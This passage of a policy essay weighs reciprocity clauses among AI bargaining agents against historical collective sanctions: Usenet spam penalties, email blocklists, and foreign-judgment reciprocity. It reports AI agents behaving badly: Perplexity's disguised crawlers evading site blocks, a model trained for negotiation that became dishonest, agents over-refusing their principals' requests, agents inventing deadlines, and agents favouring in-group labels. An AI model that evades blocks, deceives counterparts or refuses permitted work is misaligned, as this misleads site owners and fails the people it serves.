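In the case that Lee and Silzer were discussing, SPEWS had blocked a range of 8,192 addresses because one of them hosted a website advertised in spam. Silzer protested that the spam had come from somebody else's network and that the provider had already dropped the customer. Anyone who wanted to get off the list had to ask in a public newsgroup and, by Lee's account, "get flamed pretty bad" first. Another network operator thought SPEWS would give up such crude methods if it could look up who was responsible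 for each address. But if Lee was right that SPEWS listed neighbors to pressure the provider, better records would not have spared them.

### The Usenet Death Penalty

Usenet is a worldwide discussion network whose servers pass messages to each other. In the 1990s, volunteers who removed spam from it developed what they called the Usenet Death Penalty, a sanction against providers. They sent out commands that deleted every message from a provider's customers, whether or not it was spam.

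On August 1, 1997, they imposed it on dial-up accounts at UUNET, which called itself the world's largest internet provider. Their spokesman, Dennis McClain-Furmansky, said the purpose was to "mobilize the user base", according to CNN's *Spamming leads to UUNET 'death penalty'* (1997). He said UUNET's customers were paying $20 a month "for trash" and should insist on something better. Levinson published the same argument for collective sanctions six years later.

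The volunteers also wanted to protect their own machines. One administrator told CNN that his system had just handled a million messages for the first time. Forty percent were spam, 40 percent were commands to delete spam, and 20 percent were legitimate. About half of those commands were for spam from UUNET's dial-up accounts.

On August 5, UUNET (1997) announced that it would trace the sources of spam, filter messages from senders it could not identify, and stop relaying other people's mail. The volunteers lifted the penalty less than a week after imposing it, and the case became a standard example of the method working. The volunteers' own explanation, in McClain-Furmansky's *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution* (1997), was more cautious. It attributed the drop in spam to restraint by users, spammers moving to other providers, deletion and filtering by Usenet sites, and action by UUNET.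 Only the last is a reform by the provider, and deletion and filtering would reduce the spam people saw even if UUNET did nothing.

McClain-Furmansky thought the penalty had "probably" prompted the new policy. UUNET would not say whether it had, and called the volunteers misinformed and their actions illegal. The next month, Vestre (1997), in *Spammers hapless fate = ISP toil and sweat*, complained that UUNET was still connecting companies that sent spam by e-mail, and that its customers were starting to find their mail blocked.

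The remedy also restricted UUNET's customers. Its new filter stopped individual dial-up customers from posting anything through its news servers until the company could verify who was posting. Yet UUNET said the spammers were typically customers of other companies that resold its service.

Something similar happened at blueyonder, a British broadband service that faced the same penalty in May 2002. Six days before the deadline, it stopped its subscribers' messages from reaching other Usenet providers, in effect imposing the penalty on itself, as The Register's *blueyonder escapes Usenet death row* (2002) put it. It also began scanning its network for the open relays that spammers used. The volunteers called off their sanction because its purpose was "to seek remedy", not to punish. But the block left subscribers who wanted to post no better off than the penalty would have. A developer under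 pressure from reciprocity clauses might also choose the easiest way to comply, for example by stopping its agents from negotiating and leaving Dev to do the haggling.

Threatening the penalty seems to have worked at least as well as imposing it. CNN's report also says that Bell Atlantic acted against spam as soon as the volunteers warned it. In January 2000, the volunteers gave the cable internet service @Home about a week to stop the spam coming from its network. Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* (2000) reports that the organizer, David Ritz, conceded that two Canadian cable companies offering @Home were generally quite responsive to complaints, but the penalty would cover their subscribers too.

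Some of the people who stood to lose from the penalty supported it. Scott Greczkowski, who ran a 250-member group of @Home users in Connecticut, urged them to back it and to demand refunds from their cable companies if it took effect, though he admitted that those companies were not to blame. The volunteers lifted the threat that month without deleting anything. According to The Register's *Excite@Home escapes Usenet Death Penalty* (2000), "early estimates" put spam from @Home at a tenth of its level a week before. The estimates are unattributed, and a week is too short to show a lasting change.

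When the volunteers announced a pause in deleting spam, Internet News' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs* quoted one who described years of trench warfare with "no significant progress towards ending the war". But the article also reported that earlier threats had led three providers to tighten control. Pressure may have moved spammers from one provider to the next without reducing their number.

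Opinions on whether the penalty was legitimate depended partly on who was responsible for it. A free-speech campaigner told CNN that it was the worst act of censorship the internet had seen. Bell (1998), in *Netcom faces Usenet Death Penalty*, defended it as self-regulation, because each server's administrator could choose whether to obey the deletion commands. America Online and EarthLink ignored them. But Vixie had said that most administrators did not know what the commands were. Bell answered that administrators had a duty to find out, and that ignorance did not excuse carrying out a severe sanction automatically. By the same standard, a developer that adopted somebody else's list of partial codes would be responsible for checking it.

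### Paul Graham and the human shields

In June 2005, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham found that some spam filters were rejecting any e-mail that mentioned his website. Yahoo hosted the site, and the anti-spam organization Spamhaus had listed an address that thousands of Yahoo's online stores shared. In *The Destiny of Blacklists*, Graham (2005) accused Spamhaus of adopting the methods of MAPS, which he said had listed servers it knew to be clean so that innocent users would put pressure on their provider. He called this "terrorism" because it deliberately harmed innocent people to create that pressure.

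John Reid of Spamhaus had given Graham a different account of its policy. He said that hosts friendly to spammers took on ordinary customers to look respectable, and that Spamhaus listed an entire host only when the host made clear that it would not stop. Graham replied that Yahoo hosted tens of thousands of sites, and that Spamhaus accused only two of spamming.

John Levine, a consultant and author, answered in CircleID's *We Hate Spam Except, Of Course, When It's Inconvenient to Do So*. Textileshop, a Yahoo customer, had a long record of spamming, and Yahoo had done nothing despite Spamhaus's warnings. Levine argued that sparing the address for Graham's sake would have made him a human shield for every spammer on his server. A commenter added that providers could then host as many spammers as they liked, as long as they also hosted enough innocent people.

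That argument is strong where a blocker cannot stop the spammer without also stopping someone else. It justifies accepting harm to bystanders, but not seeking it. Levine first wrote that Spamhaus had listed only the address of Textileshop's website. After Graham corrected him, Levine said it was the address where Textileshop collected its orders. Blocking that address probably caught some of Textileshop's spam, so it had a protective purpose that SPEWS's second step lacked. Graham's accusation therefore fits SPEWS better than Spamhaus, at least in this case.

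The two sides also disagreed about what a customer should do. Levine asked why Graham wasn't pressing Yahoo to enforce its own policy. Graham, who had once worked there, replied that he had left six years earlier and had no more influence than any other customer. The commenter said that the only influence he needed was the ability to take his business elsewhere. Someone else asked why Graham should have to go to that trouble over a problem he had not caused. Graham's *SBL Going Bad?* reproduces a letter about a customer with four blocked addresses whom Spamhaus allegedly told, "it's your fault for using an ISP that tolerates spam".

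That reply is unfair to a customer who has just learned of the problem. It is more reasonable a few months later, if the customer could have moved easily. But moving a website takes much more work than changing a shopping app, and a business may have thousands of links and messages that point to its old address.

Graham reported within weeks that Yahoo seemed to have removed Textileshop, though he did not know why. The listing was still in place, so for the moment it could harm only innocent people. Levine then told Spamhaus that the spammer had moved. Reciprocity clauses would have the same problem whenever a developer replaced a partial code and other companies were slow to notice.

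Administrators eventually abandoned the harsher lists. By Graham's account, most of them replaced MAPS with Spamhaus because Spamhaus promised to list only real spammers. SPEWS stopped updating its list in 2006. Spamhaus was protecting about 650 million e-mail users by then and is still operating. This history is some evidence that competition restrains enforcers, because a list that blocks too much legitimate mail annoys the people it is supposed to protect. Competition might restrain penalizing agents less, because Omar would probably not notice losing $5 to a penalty, whereas people notice when an expected e-mail doesn't arrive.

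### Cloudflare and Perplexity

Many websites have a file called robots.txt that states which automated programs may visit. Nothing forces a program to obey it, so the system depends on programs identifying themselves honestly. Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries their traffic, keeps a list of verified bots that behave properly. In August 2025, it removed the AI search company Perplexity from that list.

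*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes an investigation by Cloudflare. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had blocked both of its declared programs. Cloudflare bought new web domains that no search engine had indexed, put up robots.txt files that banned every bot, and added rules that blocked Perplexity's declared programs. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers about their contents.

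According to Corral and colleagues, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared program, a second program visited, identifying itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. It switched between IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Corral and colleagues estimated that it made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared program.

They then gave ChatGPT the same test, and its program stopped after reading the robots.txt file. When they removed the ban from the file but showed the program a block notice, it stopped again, and no disguised visitor followed.

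Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's browser traffic for Perplexity's own. This challenges the estimate of 3 to 6 million requests, but it does not explain how Perplexity could describe pages on sites that had blocked its declared programs. Perplexity's more important argument was that its agents do not collect the web in advance as crawlers do. It said they fetch a page because a person has just asked a question, so blocking them means blocking that person. If that is correct, the user is a principal whose agent Cloudflare was turning away. That would be a reason to let such agents in, but it would not justify disguising them. The ChatGPT program in the test also fetches pages for users, and it stopped when the site refused it.

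Perplexity decided how its programs behaved, and its users bore the consequences, which were minor. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised program, Perplexity gave less specific answers drawn from other sources. A user could still open the page in a browser or ask ChatGPT about a site that allowed it. Removing Perplexity from the list withdrew a courtesy, and blocking the disguised program protected websites that had asked for protection. Neither measure made users worse off just to put pressure on Perplexity.

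It is harder to say whether the pressure worked. Cloudflare expected Perplexity to find new ways around the blocks as soon as it published its findings. Three months later, Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping assistant, which did not identify itself either. This suggests that Perplexity had not accepted that its agents should identify themselves, though it does not prove that the disguised crawling continued.

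Cloudflare is also not a neutral judge, since it sells tools for managing bots and a month earlier had begun a campaign to give publishers more control over AI companies' access to their sites. Its test is still a good model in one respect, because it required specific conduct that anyone with a new domain could check, and at least one of Perplexity's competitors passed.

### *Hilton v. Guyot*

Courts have argued about reciprocity for much longer. In the early 1880s, the Paris glove maker Charles Fortin & Co. sued a New York firm, A. T. Stewart & Co., in France over unpaid bills. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2025), Stewart defended the case and lost, then lost again on appeal, but by then it had moved its assets out of France. Fortin went into liquidation, and in 1885 its liquidator, Gustave Guyot, sued Stewart's successors in New York for just over a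 million francs, about $195,000.

The Supreme Court decided the case, *Hilton v. Guyot*, on June 3, 1895. Justice Horace Gray held that American courts should normally accept a foreign judgment without retrying the case if the foreign court had jurisdiction and gave both sides a fair hearing. He dismissed most of the objections to the French proceedings and left an allegation of fraud undecided. But French courts would reexamine the merits of an American judgment before enforcing it, so Gray held that a French judgment could not be conclusive in the United States. It counted as evidence of the debt, but the defendants could still dispute the claim.

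Gray based this on a long survey of other countries, many of which gave a foreign judgment only as much effect as the foreign country would give theirs. He wrote that international law rests on mutuality and reciprocity, and denied that the rule was "retaliation upon one person by reason of injustice done to another".

A developer would defend matching in much the same words, but when Omar's agent matches, it protects Omar from the agent bargaining against him. *Hilton* matched France's rule, but the benefit went to Stewart's successors, whom that rule did not harm because they were trying to avoid a debt, not collect one in France. The rule harmed Americans with judgments to enforce there, and they gained nothing from the decision unless France changed its law.

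The loss fell on Guyot, and so presumably on the glove maker's creditors. On the same day, in *Ritchie v. McMullen*, the Court accepted a Canadian judgment as conclusive because Canada would have accepted an American one. The Canadian judgment was a default judgment, meaning that the defendant had not contested the case. The Court denied the French judgment the same effect even though Stewart had fought the case through two French courts.

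Four of the nine justices dissented. Chief Justice Melville Fuller argued that foreign judgments, like American ones, should be final because litigation has to end at some point. *Turnabout Is Fair Play* (Ballard, 2006) summarizes the dissent as saying that the French judgment should stand because the court was competent, treated litigants equally whatever their nationality, and appeared to have acted honestly.

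### How most states dropped the requirement

State courts did not have to follow *Hilton*, and in 1926 New York's highest court declined to. In *Johnston v. Compagnie Générale Transatlantique*, an American had sued a French company in France over the delivery of goods, lost, and then sued again in New York. The court accepted the French judgment, saying that the case concerned "private right rather than public relations". Ballard mentions another explanation, that New York wanted to attract foreign capital by treating foreign litigants generously.

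After the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins*, federal courts generally followed state law on foreign judgments. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, published an act on foreign money judgments in 1962 and a new version in 2005. Neither requires reciprocity. As of May 2026, 29 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the 2005 act, nine more still used the 1962 act, and 12 had neither, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*. Only five states, Arizona, Florida, Massachusetts, Ohio and Texas, had added lack of reciprocity as a general reason to refuse a judgment. New Hampshire applies it to judgments from Canada. In 2006, Ballard counted nine such states, including Colorado, whose wording was unusual.

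The main moral criticism of requiring reciprocity was that private litigants suffer for their governments' policies. In *Hunt v. BP Exploration* (1980), Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote that the requirement would "arbitrarily penalize individuals for positions taken by foreign governments". He also thought it did little to change those positions, and that American judges were badly placed to decide how much recognition abroad was enough.

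Supporters replied that a creditor cannot reasonably expect better treatment abroad than his own country's courts would give a foreigner. This argument has some force as a claim about fairness between countries, but the creditor did not write his country's law and, like Emma, may never have benefited from it. A French business gained from the French rule only if it lost a case in America and had property in France to protect.

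Critics also worried about people with little money, since a large company can avoid national courts by agreeing to arbitration in advance. Ballard answers that small businesses already risk having to litigate twice, because American courts can refuse foreign judgments on other grounds. This answer is weak because most of those grounds concern the quality of the judgment or the court. A creditor can take steps to give the defendant proper notice, but can't change how his own country treats Americans.

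France's highest court did eventually stop reviewing the merits of foreign judgments, in a 1964 case called *Munzer*. But that was 69 years after *Hilton* and 38 years after New York stopped insisting on reciprocity, so the change is very weak evidence that the American rule had any effect.

### The attempt to restore it

In the early 2000s, the American Law Institute, an organization of lawyers, judges and professors, drafted a federal statute on foreign judgments that restored a reciprocity requirement. Trooboff's *Professor Linda Silberman as Private International Law Diplomat* recounts the debates. Supporters of the requirement complained that the United States had given away its bargaining power. American courts enforced most foreign judgments, while many foreign courts still resisted American ones. The law professor Stephen Burbank said that the country had led by example for more than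 75 years, "and nobody has followed".

Andreas Lowenfeld, who drafted the statute with Linda Silberman, was reluctant about reciprocity at first but came to present it as an incentive for other countries, not as a way to enforce fewer foreign judgments. The members favored the provision overwhelmingly in 2002 but only narrowly in 2004, when a motion to remove most of it failed by 66 votes to 58.

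The final proposal was fairly careful. An American court would refuse to enforce a foreign judgment if courts in the country it came from would not enforce a comparable American one. The debtor had to raise the issue and show "substantial doubt" that those courts would do so. A country would not fail the test merely for refusing to enforce punitive damages. The secretary of state could also make agreements with other governments, which would settle the question of reciprocity for every judgment they covered. According to Trooboff, Silberman hoped that such agreements would end disputes about reciprocity.

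The draft that Ballard describes also dealt with a circularity that arises when two countries each enforce judgments only from countries that enforce theirs. Each court looks to the other country's law, finds a rule that refers back to its own, and can't decide whether to enforce the judgment. Danielson's programs can get stuck in the same way. Under the draft, an American court could avoid the circularity by assuming that the new statute satisfied the other country's requirement.

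Congress has not enacted the proposal, so nobody knows whether the incentive would work. The Uniform Law Commission considered the same question while preparing its 2005 act and found "insufficient evidence" that reciprocity would do more to encourage foreign courts than its own approach. Trooboff, who supports reciprocity and attended one of the drafting meetings, says the committee barely discussed it. But in his account of the Institute's debates, supporters could show only that generosity had failed to win equal treatment, not that pressure would succeed.

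Other countries also had their own reasons to resist. According to Ballard, a 1976 draft treaty between the United States and Britain failed because British insurers feared having to pay American jury awards. Refusing to enforce British judgments would not have made those awards smaller.

The clearest sign that reciprocity rules have an effect comes from foreign courts' demands on American states. Some foreign courts ask for proof that an American state would enforce their judgments, and a statute is easier to show them than a line of court decisions. Brand (2012), in *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments*, calls this one of the driving reasons states adopted the uniform acts. If so, foreign pressure led American states to write down rules they already mostly followed. Reciprocity clauses between AI agents might similarly do more to make restrained developers publish their codes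 than to make partial developers change theirs.

Some countries may still be taking advantage of American generosity. The United States has signed but not ratified a 2019 treaty on enforcing judgments. Trooboff cites Connor Cardoso's warning that other countries have less reason to join the treaty if American states will enforce their judgments anyway. Unconditional restraint creates the same problem among agents.

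### Exit, clarity and influence

| Who paid | Could they leave? | How clear was the demand? | Influence over the rule | Did the rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of UUNET, @Home and blueyonder | Usually, by changing provider | Fairly clear: stop the spam | Little alone, more if many complained | Quickly, by the organizers' account |
| Neighbors on SPEWS or Spamhaus lists | Yes, with some work | Clear: drop a named customer | Little | Sometimes, on anecdotal evidence |
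| Perplexity's users | Easily | Very clear: identify yourself and stop when blocked | Little | Unclear |
| Creditors with French judgments | No, once they had sued in France | Vague: treat comparable judgments similarly | Almost none | After 69 years, probably for other reasons |

Companies changed fastest when the demand was clear and they could meet it in days. In these cases, the pressure also reached all of a company's customers at once. Under a Usenet Death Penalty, a provider's customers all lose Usenet together, so they know something is wrong and complain in the same week. Reciprocity clauses would also reach all of a company's customers, but they would take money one sale at a time, and Lena might never find out.

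These influences are hard to separate with so few cases, particularly as most of the successes are ones the organizers chose to publicize. Nobody compared the providers that volunteers threatened with similar ones they left alone. The size of the demand may also explain much of the difference. Blocking open relays is a small technical job, while France had to change how its courts treated every foreign judgment.

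How easily people can leave matters for fairness as well as for results. Perplexity's users lost little and could go elsewhere in seconds, so they have hardly any complaint. Graham could move his website, but only with some effort and after the harm had begun. Guyot could not leave. Fortin might have avoided the problem by suing in New York from the start, but by the time of the American case it was far too late. Like Emma, Guyot had the strongest complaint and the least ability to bring about the change the pressure was meant to produce. Compensating such people later would reduce the unfairness, but none of these practices provided for that.

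A demand that developers adopt restrained codes could be specific, like Cloudflare's, or vague, like the Supreme Court's. "Favor your principal only as far as impartial rules allow" is at least as vague as the Court's request for comparable treatment of comparable judgments, and two honest companies could disagree about whether a code complies. "Identify yourself as an agent, and accept an even split when the other side offers one" is narrower, and anyone could test it with a few hundred trial sales. The @Home case suggests adding a deadline, so that developers can comply before any of their customers lose money.

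## Whether the burden can be aimed at developers instead

A regulator could test an agent in a few hundred trial sales before deciding whether its code is partial. Omar's agent has to decide from one sale, in perhaps a few minutes, so it will sometimes be wrong. It will then penalize someone for a partial code that her agent doesn't run.

### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose 10 percent of agents are partial, and a test flags 90 percent of those but also 5 percent of the restrained ones. Of 1,000 agents, 100 are partial, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 restrained agents, so one in three of the 135 flags is a mistake.

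There are nine restrained agents for every partial one, so even a test that seems accurate, with a low error rate among restrained agents, produces many false flags. The share of flags that are false depends on how common partial agents are.

| Share of agents that are partial | Flagged rightly, per 1,000 agents | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% |
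| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 73% |

The bottom row roughly shows what would happen if reciprocity clauses succeeded in driving most partial codes out of the market. Most of the people still flagged would have restrained agents. A developer would need to make its test stricter as partial codes became rarer, or stop using it.

A wrong flag also costs a user more than a correct one. Matching leaves the user of a partial agent $15 short of an even split, but if a restrained agent with no clause of its own is flagged by mistake, its user loses $30. In the 10 percent case, the 45 users whose agents are wrongly flagged lose $1,350 in total, as much as the 90 whose agents are correctly flagged.

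A second test would help a great deal. If Omar's agent matched only after two independent tests had both flagged the other agent, it would catch 81 percent of partial agents and wrongly flag 0.25 percent of restrained ones, so about one flag in 37 would be a mistake. Deterrence would weaken only slightly. One imperfect test raises the share of restrained agents that must match from 57 to 67 percent, and requiring two raises it to 71 percent. These figures assume that the tests make unrelated mistakes, so asking the same model the same question twice would not count as a second test.

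### Judging an agent by its maker

The model behind an agent is often easy to recognize, so one could skip the test and judge the agent by the company that developed its model. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) identified which of six models they were talking to, with 98 percent accuracy, after a few turns of ordinary conversation. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes a classifier for agents that operate a web browser. It recognized most models from their clicks and timing, with scores above 70 percent on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications.

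An agent's hidden instructions are harder to recognize. White and colleagues also tested whether their system could tell if two conversations came from agents with the same instructions, using instructions it had never seen. It scored 0.77 from a single pair of conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent, but Omar's agent has only one. Even a correct match would not show whether either set of instructions is partial.

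The company's name would be a good substitute if all of its models behaved alike. PrincipalBench, a test of agents' loyalty published in June 2026, suggests they may not. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) describe the test's 75 situations, in which an agent acts for one party while another, also played by a language model, pressures it. In one, the agent is asking $15,000 for a used car, and the buyer tries to learn the owner's minimum, which is $12,000. An agent fails if it reveals the minimum, gives way under pressure or hints that the owner is in a hurry. It also fails if it becomes so guarded that it refuses its own principal's reasonable requests.

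Li and Shi compared 13 models on a core of 36 situations, each under three sets of instructions, and repeated the comparison five times. Nine models failed their principal in less than 20 percent of cases, three failed in 54 to 75 percent, almost always by refusing too much, and one was in between. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B failed in 16.5 percent of cases and its later Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3 percent, so anyone judging the later model by the earlier one would have been badly wrong.

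The developer's name was still somewhat informative. All three Google models and both Anthropic models were in the better group, and both OpenAI models were in the worse one. However, PrincipalBench measures how agents fail the people they represent, not how they treat the other side, so it shows variation in a trait related to partiality rather than in partiality itself.

Li and Shi's discussion of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 comes closer to partiality. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on resisting hostile agents, and found that this had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. A seller's agent that treated the two models alike because Anthropic made both would have missed a difference that matters to the seller.

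Instructions can also change an agent's behavior. Li and Shi wrote a prompt of seven rules for loyal agents. In one run, it cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25 to 12 percent but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini from 44 to 76 percent. Two apps built on the same model could therefore treat Omar quite differently. A recent test of the specific release with the app's own instructions would be better evidence.

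### What a label does to a language model

A clause that depends on the maker's name also gives the agent a group label, and language models can respond to such labels in ways nobody asked for.

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, simulated populations of 20 agents and assigned half to an invented group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met another at random and chose one of six actions, such as complimenting, cooperating, staying neutral or criticizing. These choices raised or lowered trust scores from 0 to 1, which the agents could see. Lee tested six small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and ran each condition 20 times per model.

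When the labels were hidden, agents trusted both groups equally. When they were visible, agents in every model favored their own group, and by the end they trusted it more by 0.014 to 0.100, depending on the model. The standardized effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) ranged from 0.84 to 4.52. Lee warns against judging these on the usual scale, where 0.8 counts as large, because they measure how consistent the effect was across matched runs. In behavior, the most biased model, Qwen3-8B, stayed neutral 30 percentage points more often with the other group than with its own. The least biased, OLMo-2-7B, cooperated about 6 points more often with its own group.

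The agents rarely became hostile. They were warm to their own group and neutral to the other, so an auditor would have found nothing wrong in a log of how often they criticized anyone. The auditor would have to check who received the favors.

Unlike Lee's labels, a developer's name carries some information, so some unequal treatment under a clause would not be bias. Trust also affected later choices in the simulation, which let small differences build up. Large commercial models might behave better. The study is a reason to test agents that have a clause, but it doesn't prove that they would discriminate.

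A later experiment used labels closer to those a clause would use. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into games they could win only together, such as agreeing on a leader. When agents saw which family each belonged to, they split into factions along those lines; without labels, no such factions formed. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers had shuffled them, and also formed around color names. Success in the cooperative games fell from 96 to 81 percent.

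Not every label has a large effect. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that models rated the same text only 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that they had written it than when told that another model had. Rating a text is a different task from choosing whom to trust, which may partly explain the smaller effect.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the family name from the agents while the system that coordinates them keeps it for accountability. A marketplace could do the same, telling Omar's agent only how the other agent is likely to bargain and keeping the family name so that it can hold the right company responsible. A developer could also use the shuffled labels in its own tests. If its agent bargains harder with the same opponent after the developer changes the name, the agent is responding to the name.

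### Notice and a chance to choose restraint

Even with a perfect test, Emma would still bear the burden of her employer's choice. Several safeguards could reduce that burden or give her a way to avoid it, but some also weaken the pressure on her agent's developer.

Omar's agent could warn people before it matches their agents' behavior and invite them to have their agents show restraint. But the warning would have to go through those agents to reach them. In their loyalty prompt, Li and Shi tell an agent to treat the other side as a stranger it can't verify, and that side's reasonable-sounding requests as negotiating tactics. An agent with that prompt might well discard the warning. A marketplace could avoid this by sending the warning directly to the buyer's phone.

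Suppose Dev receives the message and accepts restraint for this sale. If he does so whenever he receives one, he gets $50 from sellers with a clause and still gets $70 from sellers without one. His partial agent never leaves him worse off than a restrained one would, so he has no reason to replace it. An offer that people can accept one sale at a time is fair to them but removes almost all the deterrence.

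Omar's agent could instead ask for a standing instruction telling Dev's agent to show restraint toward everyone from then on. This would keep more of the pressure, but Omar's agent could not easily verify it, and Dev might reverse it the next morning. It would also make the deal over this van depend on how Dev treats strangers, which has nothing to do with protecting Omar. Neither offer helps Emma if her agent's settings are locked.

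### Judging conduct in the sale

Omar's agent could respond only to what the other agent does, regardless of its code or maker. It would show restraint at first, then start matching the other agent's conduct if that agent rejected an even split or invented a deadline. Carla's agent and Emma's would get the same fair start as anyone else's, which largely answers the complaint about sorting people by product. A restrained agent would also not be treated worse because its maker had a bad reputation.

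This approach can miss partiality that leaves no trace in the conversation, such as an agent keeping quiet about something Omar would want to know. Even if every restrained agent used it and never raised a false alarm, it would have to catch more than 57 percent of partial agents to make a strong partial code unprofitable. A test that caught 90 percent would work if about 63 percent of restrained agents used it. This approach therefore weakens deterrence modestly when partial agents haggle openly, as they do over a van's price, and more when they take advantage quietly.

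It does not answer Emma's complaint about desert. Her agent invented the deadline, and she may not know that it did.

### Limits on severity

A developer could also limit how much its agents take from anyone. The less they take, the more of them there must be in the market before a partial code stops being advantageous.

| Response to a partial agent | Its principal gets | Share of restrained agents that must respond this way |
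|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $25 | 44% |
| Matching | $35 | 57% |
| Milder matching | $40 | 67% |
| Even split, take it or leave it | $50 | No share is enough |

Ruling out penalties answers the complaint about leverage, because whatever remains is there to protect Omar.

If the other agent accepts it, a firm offer of an even split leaves Lena no worse off than she would be with a restrained agent, so it gives her no reason to switch. That may not matter, because Omar gets his full $50 and a partial agent gains nothing from any seller who makes such an offer. If most sellers made one, a partial code would be a nuisance that rarely gained its users anything, and there would be much less harm to deter. Sellers whose agents make no such offer would still lose, as would people who haggle for themselves.

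### Appeals

People whose agents are wrongly flagged need a way to correct the mistake. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from the Office of US Senator Mark Warner, contains a procedure that could be adapted for this. The bill would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to let people use agents of their choice. A platform that turned an agent away on privacy or security grounds would have to give the agent's provider its reasons, report them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and allow the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC, which could overturn a refusal that was arbitrary or unsupported.

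The procedure rightly puts the burden on the company that can change the agent. But the agent may stay blocked during the 14 days, and the platform does not have to notify the users. For reciprocity clauses, the notice should come before any matching starts. Nobody will appeal over $15 on a van, so an appeal makes sense only against the classification as a whole. One successful appeal by a developer could then protect all of its customers, and apart from the delay it would do little to weaken deterrence.

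### Duties of loyalty

A more direct approach is to regulate developers, and the main American proposals do this through duties of loyalty. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose requiring companies that develop or deploy agents to act in their users' best interests, beginning in fields such as health care and finance. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users toward their own products, limit what they do with users' data and get consent before certain high-stakes actions.

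The brief addresses agents that serve a company at the user's expense, such as a travel agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning a cheaper one. Under a partial code, an agent instead serves the user at a stranger's expense. None of the four obligations would prevent Lena's agent from taking $70.

Warner's draft also imposes no duties toward the other side of a deal. An agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user could inspect. About the only protection for outsiders is that a platform could exclude an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity.

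Such duties could even increase partiality. Suppose Dev's restrained agent settles for a $50 gain when it could have won him $70. Dev could argue that he reasonably expected the lowest price his agent could get, though it would be odd to call this harm when he gained from the sale. The developer could not safely rely on its terms of service, because under the draft neither contracts nor consent can waive these duties. An instruction from Dev to be fair would count as a direction, but few people give their agents such instructions. A cautious developer might decide that hard bargaining is legally safer.

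The draft would also make penalties hard to defend, because each one causes the agent's own user a foreseeable loss. Matching would be much easier to justify because it leaves the user better off. So the draft would probably discourage penalties and permit matching, while putting some pressure on agents that are restrained with everyone.

Loyalty does not have to create this tension. A lawyer owes a client loyalty but may not lie to the other side, because professional rules also impose duties to outsiders. A sentence stating that an agent can deal honestly or accept an even split without failing its user would remove most of the pressure. Anthropic's trouble with Opus 4.7 suggests that the training needs similar care, because teaching an agent to stand firm against the other side can also teach it to deceive that side.

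Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill does not settle how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share losses when an agent acts without authorization. It also leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user.

Genasci Smith and colleagues also want agents to carry credentials that let the other side check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorized. This would make it easier to hold the right company responsible, but it would also reveal the company's name to the other agent, with the risks that Del Giudice and colleagues found. A marketplace could check the credentials and pass on only the authorization.

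### The exporters who paid for bananas

If Emma has to bear a loss now, someone could compensate her later. European exporters asked for compensation after a trade dispute and were refused.

In 1993, the European Community, which later became part of the European Union, adopted import rules that favored bananas from certain African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the rules broke its agreements. The Community amended them, but not enough, and in 1999 the WTO authorized the United States to retaliate against up to $191.4 million of European trade a year. The United States put 100 percent duties on goods including batteries, spectacle cases and bed linen.

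Two of the companies affected were Italian, the battery maker FIAMM and the spectacle-case maker Fedon. They sought €10.8 million and €2.3 million respectively in compensation from the Community, according to Alemanno (2008) in *European Court rejects damages claim from innocent bystanders*.

A lower court rejected their claims in 2005 but held that the Community might have to compensate companies even for damage caused by its lawful conduct, if that damage was "unusual and special". Damage was unusual if it went beyond the normal economic risks of a trade, and special if it fell disproportionately on a particular group of businesses. The court decided that retaliation was a normal risk of exporting, so the damage was not unusual.

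On September 9, 2008, the European Court of Justice ruled that the Community did not have to compensate exporters harmed by foreign retaliation over its banana rules. According to the court's press release, *The Community cannot be called upon to make good damage* (2008), European courts could not review those rules against WTO agreements, and Community law provided no compensation for harm caused by lawful legislation in such cases. An exporter has no property right in its market share and must be aware that foreign countries may retaliate. The court left a narrow exception for legislation that impairs the right to property or to pursue a trade in a "disproportionate and intolerable" way, perhaps because the legislation provides no compensation.

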